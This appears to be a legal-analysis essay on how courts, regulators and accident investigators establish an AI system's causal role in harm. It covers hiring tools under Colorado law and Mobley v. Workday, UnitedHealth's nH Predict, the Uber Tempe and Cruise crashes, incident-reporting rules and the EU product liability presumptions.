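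The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or benefits. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", and it must actually affect the outcome, whereas the old definition covered what an output could do. The change may make little difference, because the act lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways to affect an outcome, and most hiring tools do at least one of those.

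Colorado's attorney general has been drafting rules to clarify the phrase. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, an output would be de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it would be de minimis if it was not "a substantial factor", which might be the case if independent information played a "significantly larger role". The interim draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. That draft therefore brings back "substantial factor" from the repealed law, with a stricter meaning.

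Both standards came with a presumption of causation, which the interim draft kept. The tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the tool scored or ranked the applicant, the decision-maker saw the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this by showing that a reviewer with the necessary knowledge and authority independently examined substantial other information, and that this information supported the same result. All 950 rejections that the recruiter accepted would trigger the presumption, and the employer would have to rebut it one applicant at a time.

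Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it applies even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion on her own. That fairly describes what triggers the presumption. But the employer has the records of the review and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce them.

The grounds for rebuttal seem to me the weaker part of the scheme.

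A recruiter who saw "reject" on the screen before she opened the application can honestly say that she studied it and agreed, although the label may have shaped what she noticed. A judgment she recorded before the output was available to her would be better evidence, and Standard 1 named this kind of record. The interim draft may still allow it, since it accepts other evidence from the time of the decision. EPIC, a privacy group, told regulators in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. As of early December 2026, the final rules do not appear to have been published.

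| Law | Threshold | Recruiter who reads every file | Recruiter who approves in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision-maker "draws strongly" on the output | Arguable | Covered |
| EU AI Act Article 86 | Decision "on the basis of the output" | Probably covered | Covered |
| California | No qualifying human involvement | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado | Output "materially influences" the decision | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut | Covered |

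Colorado's act gives applicants no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties. In discrimination claims under existing state law, however, courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the decision. Contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination are generally void.

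Under this rule, the developer will want to prove that the recruiter used her own judgment, while the employer will want to prove that she followed the tool, so that the developer shares liability. But proving that would also show that the employer owed the applicant notice and an opportunity for human review, which it may never have given.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is the leading American case on who is legally responsible for a hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

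Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. However, the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of its customers. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's tools the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which employers traditionally did themselves. Lin distinguished these tools from software that mechanically applies the employer's own criteria, such as a spreadsheet with a filter. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, but she allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. Those claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

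The agent theory depends on what the tool did. If a recruiter at each company decided for herself whether to reject Mobley, the employers delegated much less to Workday. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, and Lin thought this supported an inference that no person had made the decision. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the employer delegated the decision to Workday, because an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a particular license, could also produce an instant refusal at night. In that case the tool would be closer to the spreadsheet. A long run of rejections from different employers is also ambiguous, because either a shared tool or a gap in his qualifications could explain it.

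The settings and logs would be much better evidence. They could show whether the software ranked him, moved him to a rejected list or sent the email, and whether anybody had opened his application by then. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 500 ranked applications, the person in 300th place is rejected because of the ranking. Nobody decided to reject that person, even though a human chose everyone who advanced.

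In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claims to proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, covering applications since September 2020. Workday objected that its customers used the tools in different ways, but Lin held that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. That July, she included people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Workday can challenge the collective action again once there is more evidence. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants.

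### But-for cause in discrimination law

In a claim of intentional discrimination, the causal question is about the worker's protected characteristic rather than the AI tool. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a worker alleging deliberate age discrimination must prove that the employer would not have made the decision but for her age. She does not have to prove that she would have succeeded if the employer had used no AI. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court added that a decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot avoid liability merely by naming another one. For claims about race or sex, federal employment law requires only that the characteristic was "a motivating factor", although the employer can limit the remedies by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

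Suppose the tool lowers an applicant's score because of the year she graduated. An expert changes only the year and finds that the tool would have passed her, so the recruiter would have had no rejection to approve. Age made the difference, even if the recruiter has no prejudice and never noticed the date.

The question of intent remains. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), biased supervisors had made reports that led an unbiased official to fire an employee. The Supreme Court held that the official's review did not automatically relieve the hospital of liability. Applicants can cite *Staub* when an employer argues that a neutral person signed the rejection, but the ruling relied on the supervisors' hostile motive. It would fit an employer that knowingly set the tool to mark down older people, but it fits poorly if the tool picked up the pattern from old hiring records without anyone knowing.

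Disparate impact avoids that difficulty, so most of the weight in AI cases will probably fall on it. The claimant has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. Human approval matters here only if it changes the result. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 60% of women and 40% of men, and the recruiter accepts 95% of the rejections in each group and adds none of her own:

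- Women who advance: 100% − (0.95 × 60%) = 43%
- Men who advance: 100% − (0.95 × 40%) = 62%

Women advance at 69% of the men's rate. Without the recruiter's review, the figure would have been 67%, so her review has made almost no difference. Both figures are below 80%, the level under which a long-used rule of thumb in American hiring cases sees a warning sign. The employer also could not defend itself by favoring women at a later stage, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process.

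English law helps claimants on a related point. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority civil servants failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but did not have to explain why the test had this effect. An opaque hiring tool raises much the same problem.

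### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In *Lokken*, the claimants say that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to make decisions it had promised a doctor would make. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the public health insurance for older Americans. The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home while he still needed treatment, and his family spent about $150,000 before he died the next year.

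The claimants allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the nH Predict tool, and disciplined or dismissed employees who did not. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide for planning care and that medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court does not need to review Medicare's coverage rules to decide whether the company kept that promise. The parties have since disputed discovery, but as of early December 2026 there is no known ruling on whether the tool displaced the doctors.

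The contract claim makes part of the proof easier. If the company promised that a doctor would decide and the algorithm decided instead, the company breached the contract, whether or not the prediction was accurate. To recover the cost of the care, though, the families would normally have to show that a doctor using her own judgment would have approved it.

The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The high success rate suggests that many of the contested denials were wrong. It is less informative about patients who did not appeal, who may have had weaker cases, and it does not show that the tool caused the errors. The alleged 1% target is more direct evidence of the tool's influence. Recovery times vary widely, so stays that nearly always matched a forecast so closely would be hard to explain if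 doctors were judging each patient separately.

### Was the review real?

Courts have already discounted nominal human review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app after software had flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

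The time a reviewer spent on a decision is often the easiest evidence to check. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had used a simple matching program to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but longer times are more ambiguous because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

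An override rate has to be compared with the tool's error rate. Suppose testing shows that 15% of the tool's rejections are mistakes. Of the 1,000 people it marked for rejection, about 150 should have advanced, and the recruiter advanced 50. Even if all 50 overrides were correct, she approved about 100 mistakes. If only 4% of the rejections were mistakes, or about 40, the same 50 overrides might reflect careful work. Overrides that favor stronger applications also suggest that she read them, while overrides that favor colleagues' friends do not.

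Training and authority show whether the recruiter could have disagreed, but she may still not have dared to if overrides were penalized. An employer that makes her write a paragraph for each override but nothing for each approval makes agreement easier, even without a formal target. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that regulators have since revised, addressed reviews requested by rejected applicants. The reviewer would need protection from retaliation and from steering by management, and the company would have to keep her training record, the times of the review, the evidence she had and her written reasons.

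Even a conscientious reviewer may follow an AI tool more than she realizes. In an experiment that Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2025, 528 people chose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. They followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no careers at stake, but the study compared the same kind of decision with and without the tool, a comparison that real cases usually lack.

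An employer or regulator could estimate how many rejections the tool caused by giving a random sample of the applications to trained recruiters who cannot see its output. Suppose the results imply that these recruiters would have rejected 800 of the original 1,000 applicants, all of them among the 950 rejected by the recruiter who saw it. The tool then caused about 150 rejections, and a regulator could act on that finding. But the chance that the tool caused any particular one of the 950 rejections is only about 16%, so an applicant with no other evidence would fail to prove causation on the balance of probabilities.

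## How do accident investigators and safety regulators establish an AI's part?

A regulator can act on evidence too weak to win an individual lawsuit, because its aim is to prevent future harm rather than compensate a victim. Accident investigators work the same way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looks for everything that contributed to an accident, whether or not anyone breached a duty, and recommends changes. It does not decide who is liable, and its regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties".

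A court must decide whether the harm would probably not have happened without a particular wrong, but an investigator can count a factor as a cause because it made the accident more likely, even if nobody can prove that the accident would not have happened without it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, ready in theory to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's own data:

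| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
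| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it assumed that she was standing still or, after classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, that she would follow her lane. It therefore never detected that she was walking steadily toward the car's path.

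The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited before any emergency maneuver and did not alert the operator in the meantime. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding a limit of about 0.7 g. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

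At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was going 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 mph.

The Board also had evidence about another comparison case, in which the driver was attentive. Vasquez was looking down toward her phone from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In a test four nights later, a police officer could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away, almost 10 seconds' travel at 45 mph. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have given an attentive driver time to react.

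The SUV also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of 20 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the Board that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

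### One crash, several answers

On this evidence, Vasquez's inattention, the disabled Volvo system and the design of Uber's software were each probably a but-for cause. The Board named only Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

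The statement of probable cause omits the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian. The Board reasoned that a system under development can be expected to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This reasoning suits prevention, because advice about supervising operators applies to every company that tests such cars. But anyone who read only that statement would think the software had hardly mattered. The Board's finding on the Volvo system was also weaker than a court would need. The Board found that disabling the system "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risks of testing, but it did not find that the system would have saved Herzberg.

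In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Endangerment requires proof that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so Vasquez's conviction does not establish that she caused Herzberg's. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and no civil jury divided the responsibility.

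These outcomes are compatible because the Board could blame a company's safety culture without finding that anyone had committed a crime, whereas a prosecutor had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant had committed one.

### Injuries that can be separated

The injuries in a San Francisco collision on October 2, 2023, were easier to separate by cause than Herzberg's death, which was a single, indivisible harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived.

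Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the Cruise car hit the pedestrian because another driver had launched her into its path. The software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which led the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes that decision to three errors. The software did not detect where the woman was, and it misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position.

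Her injuries therefore came from the first car's impact, the Cruise car's impact and the dragging. When the evidence allows a court to separate injuries, a defendant generally pays only for those it caused. If Exponent was right, Cruise would owe damages only for the dragging, because the woman would have suffered the other injuries even if the car had stayed where it was. Doctors can probably tell a scraping wound from a fracture caused by an impact, but dividing blood loss or psychological trauma would be much harder. Under the *Restatement (Third)* volume on product liability (1998), the manufacturer of a defective product that makes an injury worse pays for the additional harm, but it is liable for the whole injury if the evidence doesn't allow a division.

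Separating the injuries would help the first driver less. Knocking a pedestrian into traffic creates an obvious risk that another car will run her over, so the first driver could be liable for all three sets of injuries.

The woman's lawyers could also argue, without contradicting Exponent's analysis, that a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing a pedestrian in the next lane, before anyone hit her. If that is right, Cruise might be responsible for its car hitting her as well as dragging her.

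The same issue arose in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed, but a driver approaching at 10 mph might not have hit the child. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

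Investigators also depend on what the company tells them. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because the state said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Cruise did mention it in a later report to NHTSA. The omission mattered to causation because, without the dragging, the first driver appears to be at fault for the Cruise car's part in the collision too. The public account of the collision comes mainly from two reports that Cruise commissioned. According to Koopman (2024), an engineer who studied both, the 109-page report by a law firm largely covers who knew what and who told whom. The other report, Exponent's 86-page technical analysis, is redacted.

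### When a company has to report

Safety regulators cannot wait for proof of causation before they hear about an accident, so reporting rules set a low threshold. The exact words differ:

| Rule | Required link between the system and the harm | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Information "reasonably suggests" that the device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury | 30 days |
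| NHTSA, automated driving and driver assistance | System engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash; a car that hit nothing is included if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" | 5 days for serious crashes |
| EU AI Act, most serious incidents | Incident "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm; report due once the provider establishes a "causal link" or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" | At most 15 days |
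| EU AI Act, deaths | Report due as soon as the provider or deployer "suspects" a causal relationship | At most 10 days |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has the lowest threshold of these. If the car physically hits someone, the manufacturer does not have to consider causation. It must report the crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of the listed results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. The duty applies even if the driver made a mistake, so a crash like the one in *Benavides* would be reportable. An unverified allegation in a lawsuit or news story can also trigger the duty.

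Because the threshold is so low, the number of reports is a poor measure of how many crashes the systems caused. NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may reflect a defect and to identify crashes that need follow-up, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), which seeks a three-year extension of the data collection.

The FDA's threshold does include causation, but the words "may have" weaken it considerably, and its definition of "caused or contributed" extends to user error. So if the sepsis tool is a regulated device, the nurse's failure to call a doctor would not excuse leaving the death unreported. The death is more likely to go unreported because nobody suspects the tool. Staff can easily recognize a false alarm, but they may never learn that an alert should have appeared and did not.

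The AI Act's wording is closest to an ordinary legal test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This is the but-for test, though the phrase "in its concrete form" could make it broader than the version in *Barnett*. If a system's error brought a dying patient's death forward by a day, the death would not have occurred in its concrete form without the error. The Commission's examples of indirect causation include a doctor who misses a condition because a system wrongly rated the patient as low risk, and a lender who refuses a loan because of a faulty score. The duty to report therefore applies even when a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm.

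The draft is narrower than the FDA's rule in one respect, because it excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors. A provider could use this exclusion to avoid reporting a death in which a nurse also made a mistake. That argument should usually fail, since missing a problem when the screen shows no alert is a predictable error.

### The AI Act's dates and gaps

Companies in the EU may not have to file any of these reports yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. But it did not postpone the reporting duty, which is in a different chapter of the Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the duty's start date as August 2, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring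 requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as applicable since then to AI in some regulated products.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says instead that the duty starts on the later dates. That reading seems stronger, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the article that defines those systems is among the postponed rules. A Council of the European Union document about the original proposal also said that no system counts as high-risk until that article applies.

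Even then, the duty will leave out many accidents. It will not cover cars, which have their own EU safety legislation. For medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths fall under the separate rules on devices. Neither the Tempe crash nor the sepsis patient's death would have to be reported under Article 73. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In hiring and credit, the Commission's draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so the wrongful rejection of one applicant would not have to be reported.

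### What a claimant can use in court

A family suing over a crash like the one in Tempe could not show the jury the Board's conclusions. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), bars any part of an NTSB report about an accident from being admitted or used in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The rule keeps the Board out of litigation and leaves jurors to decide the cause themselves. It also makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

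Excluding the Board's own report, which states the probable cause, matters less than it might seem because the Board's regulations let parties use its investigators' factual reports. Lawyers could therefore present the timeline of the software's classifications and ask their own expert to interpret it. To use Volvo's simulation, they would need an expert who could defend its assumptions under cross-examination. The statute mentions only civil actions for damages, so it does not by itself keep the Board's report out of a criminal trial.

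Other American agencies' findings are easier to use in court. The federal rules of evidence allow factual findings from an official investigation in civil cases unless they seem untrustworthy, and in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) the Supreme Court held that these findings can include an investigator's conclusions. A jury could therefore hear that NHTSA found a driving system defective, though the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused her crash. Incident reports are much weaker evidence. A manufacturer's report to the FDA is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the harm, and a hospital's report is generally inadmissible in private lawsuits unless the hospital knew the report was false.

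English judges are more willing to consider investigators' opinions. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the family of a man killed in a light aircraft sued the pilot and relied on a report by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The Court of Appeal held that the report, including its expert opinions, was admissible and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it.

In the EU, claimants may learn more from a regulator's decision than from its files. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, among the year's main changes. The office can now order a company to explain how a system under its supervision works and to keep relevant data. But it may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include helping someone sue for damages. It must publish its decisions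 on breaches. A claimant could cite one as evidence that the company broke the rules, but she would still need evidence that the breach caused her harm.

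## Who carries the burden when nobody can explain the system?

The claimant has to prove causation, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or if there is none. This is hard on people harmed by AI, because the developer usually has the logs, the test results and the only staff who understand the software. Judges and legislators have several ways to ease the burden when nobody could fairly expect an injured person to explain what went wrong. Some allow an inference, which lets a judge or jury find for the claimant on limited evidence but does not require it. Others create a presumption, which the court must apply unless the defendant rebuts it.

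### When the accident is itself evidence

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say why it fell. The court held that he did not have to, because barrels seldom fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It normally applies only when the accident is of a kind that does not happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

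A driverless car that hits a wall in an empty car park might meet both conditions. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose probably fails the first, because carefully built chatbots also make mistakes and jurors don't know from everyday experience how often. The second is hard to meet for the sepsis tool, because the developer wrote the software, the hospital set the alert level and the ward staff watched the screen. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court relaxed the control requirement for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and called on everyone who had looked after him to explain. Courts have seldom extended that ruling beyond patients in similar situations.

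*Res ipsa loquitur* also does more to prove carelessness than to prove causation. Nobody doubted that the barrel had injured Byrne, but the sepsis patient's family would still have to prove that an alert would have saved her.

Product liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a claimant need not identify a specific defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something other than a defect that existed when the product was sold. In 2013, a federal judge in California, James Selna, let a claim go to trial over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly sped up by itself, although the driver's experts could not identify the exact software fault behind the crash.

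A car that accelerates against the driver's wishes has plainly malfunctioned, but a screening tool that misses a patient may not have, because even a sound one misses some. Suppose that of every 100 patients with sepsis, a sound version of the tool misses 15, and the faulty version misses those 15 and 5 more. The fault explains only 5 of the faulty version's 20 misses, or 25%. Among patients with a pending laboratory result, the faulty version might miss 60 of every 100 where the sound one misses 15. The fault would explain 45 of those 60 misses, or 75%, and an inference of defect would be reasonable. But the family would need the developer's test data to know these rates. The developer might also object that the fault arrived in an update after the sale, and the family would have to answer that the developer distributed the update too.

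### Two hunters and one pellet

Sometimes the claimant can prove that several people were careless but not which of them hurt her. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired toward a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither could. American lawyers call this rule alternative liability. The claimant normally has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and show that each of them was careless.

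Alternative liability could help the man who took a dangerous dose after three chatbots gave him careless advice, though the English *Fairchild* exception probably would not. But alternative liability fails if one of the defendants was not careless. If a harmful answer came from either a general-purpose model or the software built around it, and only one of the two companies was careless, shifting the burden could make the careless company pay for the blameless company's error. Market-share liability, which California created in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for makers of a pregnancy drug, divides the damages according to sales. It depends on the products being practically identical, which competing AI models are not.

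### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts presumptions into legislation, replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules, and defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from December 9). It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. An applicant denied a job or a loan because of a faulty score cannot claim compensation under it.

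Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then sets out the presumptions:

| Article | What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
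| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the defect or the link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national judges to infer both defect and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. But it ruled out treating causation as automatically established whenever certain facts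 were present. The directive goes further by requiring a court to apply a presumption once the claimant meets its conditions.

### An AI medical device under Article 10

Suppose the sepsis tool first went on sale in 2027 and the patient died in a German hospital. Her family would sue the developer as the manufacturer. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it had built the tool for its own use or substantially modified it, and choosing one of the available alert levels probably would not count as a substantial modification.

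The family would first try to prove the defect directly, by showing that the tool treated a missing result as normal. Article 7 helps them a little, because it requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. But a missed patient does not automatically prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect screening tool.

The court would presume a defect if the developer withheld evidence it had to disclose, or if the tool did not comply with a mandatory safety rule. For now, that would have to be a rule on medical devices, because the AI Act's postponed requirements would not yet apply. The presumption about obvious malfunctions, such as a bottle exploding on the table, would be of little use because when the tool wrongly raises no alert, the result looks exactly like a correct negative.

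Once the family has established the defect, Article 10(3) could relieve them of most of what they still have to prove. If the defect stops a sepsis tool from sending alerts, death from late treatment seems "typically consistent with the defect in question". The court would then presume every step from the defect to the death, including the two most likely to defeat the claim under the ordinary rule, which are the nurse's response and the effect of the antibiotics. The family would be in a weaker position if they had established the defect only because the developer withheld evidence, since the court would not know what the defect was and would find it hard to say what damage is typical of it.

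Article 10(4) is the fallback for a claimant who faces excessive difficulties in proving her case. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give machine learning as an example of technical complexity. Under the recitals, she must argue that she faces such difficulties, but she need not prove them or explain how the AI system works. She must still show that the defect or the causal link is "likely".

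The value of that concession depends on the country. A German judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so accepting what is merely likely is a large change. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not. Northern Irish courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant who qualifies for the presumption has already proved her case without it.

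The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It could use the hospital's records to show that the infection was already untreatable by the time a corrected tool would have sent its alert, or that ward staff routinely dismissed alerts. The directive does not specify how strong this evidence must be. Under German procedure, a party facing a statutory presumption normally has to prove the opposite, not just raise doubt.

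The developer also has a defense if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense would be unlikely to work for the missing laboratory result, which a simple test would have exposed. It is more likely to defeat claims about behavior that nobody understands even afterwards. But a developer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect first appeared in an update.

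### When a third party was also at fault

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else's act or omission also caused the damage. The developer would owe the family full compensation even if the nurse was negligent, and could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. Under a rule like this, Tesla would have owed all the compensation in *Benavides*, not just its 33%, and would have had to seek the driver's share from him.

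Article 13 applies only if the defect was one of the causes. A developer will therefore gain little from arguing that the nurse was careless, and much more from arguing that she would have ignored the alert. The injured person's own fault, however, can reduce or eliminate the damages, so a chatbot company sued by a user who got around its safety measures would still have an argument.

### Which countries are ready

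A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. Many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported around August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. It found no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's public consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

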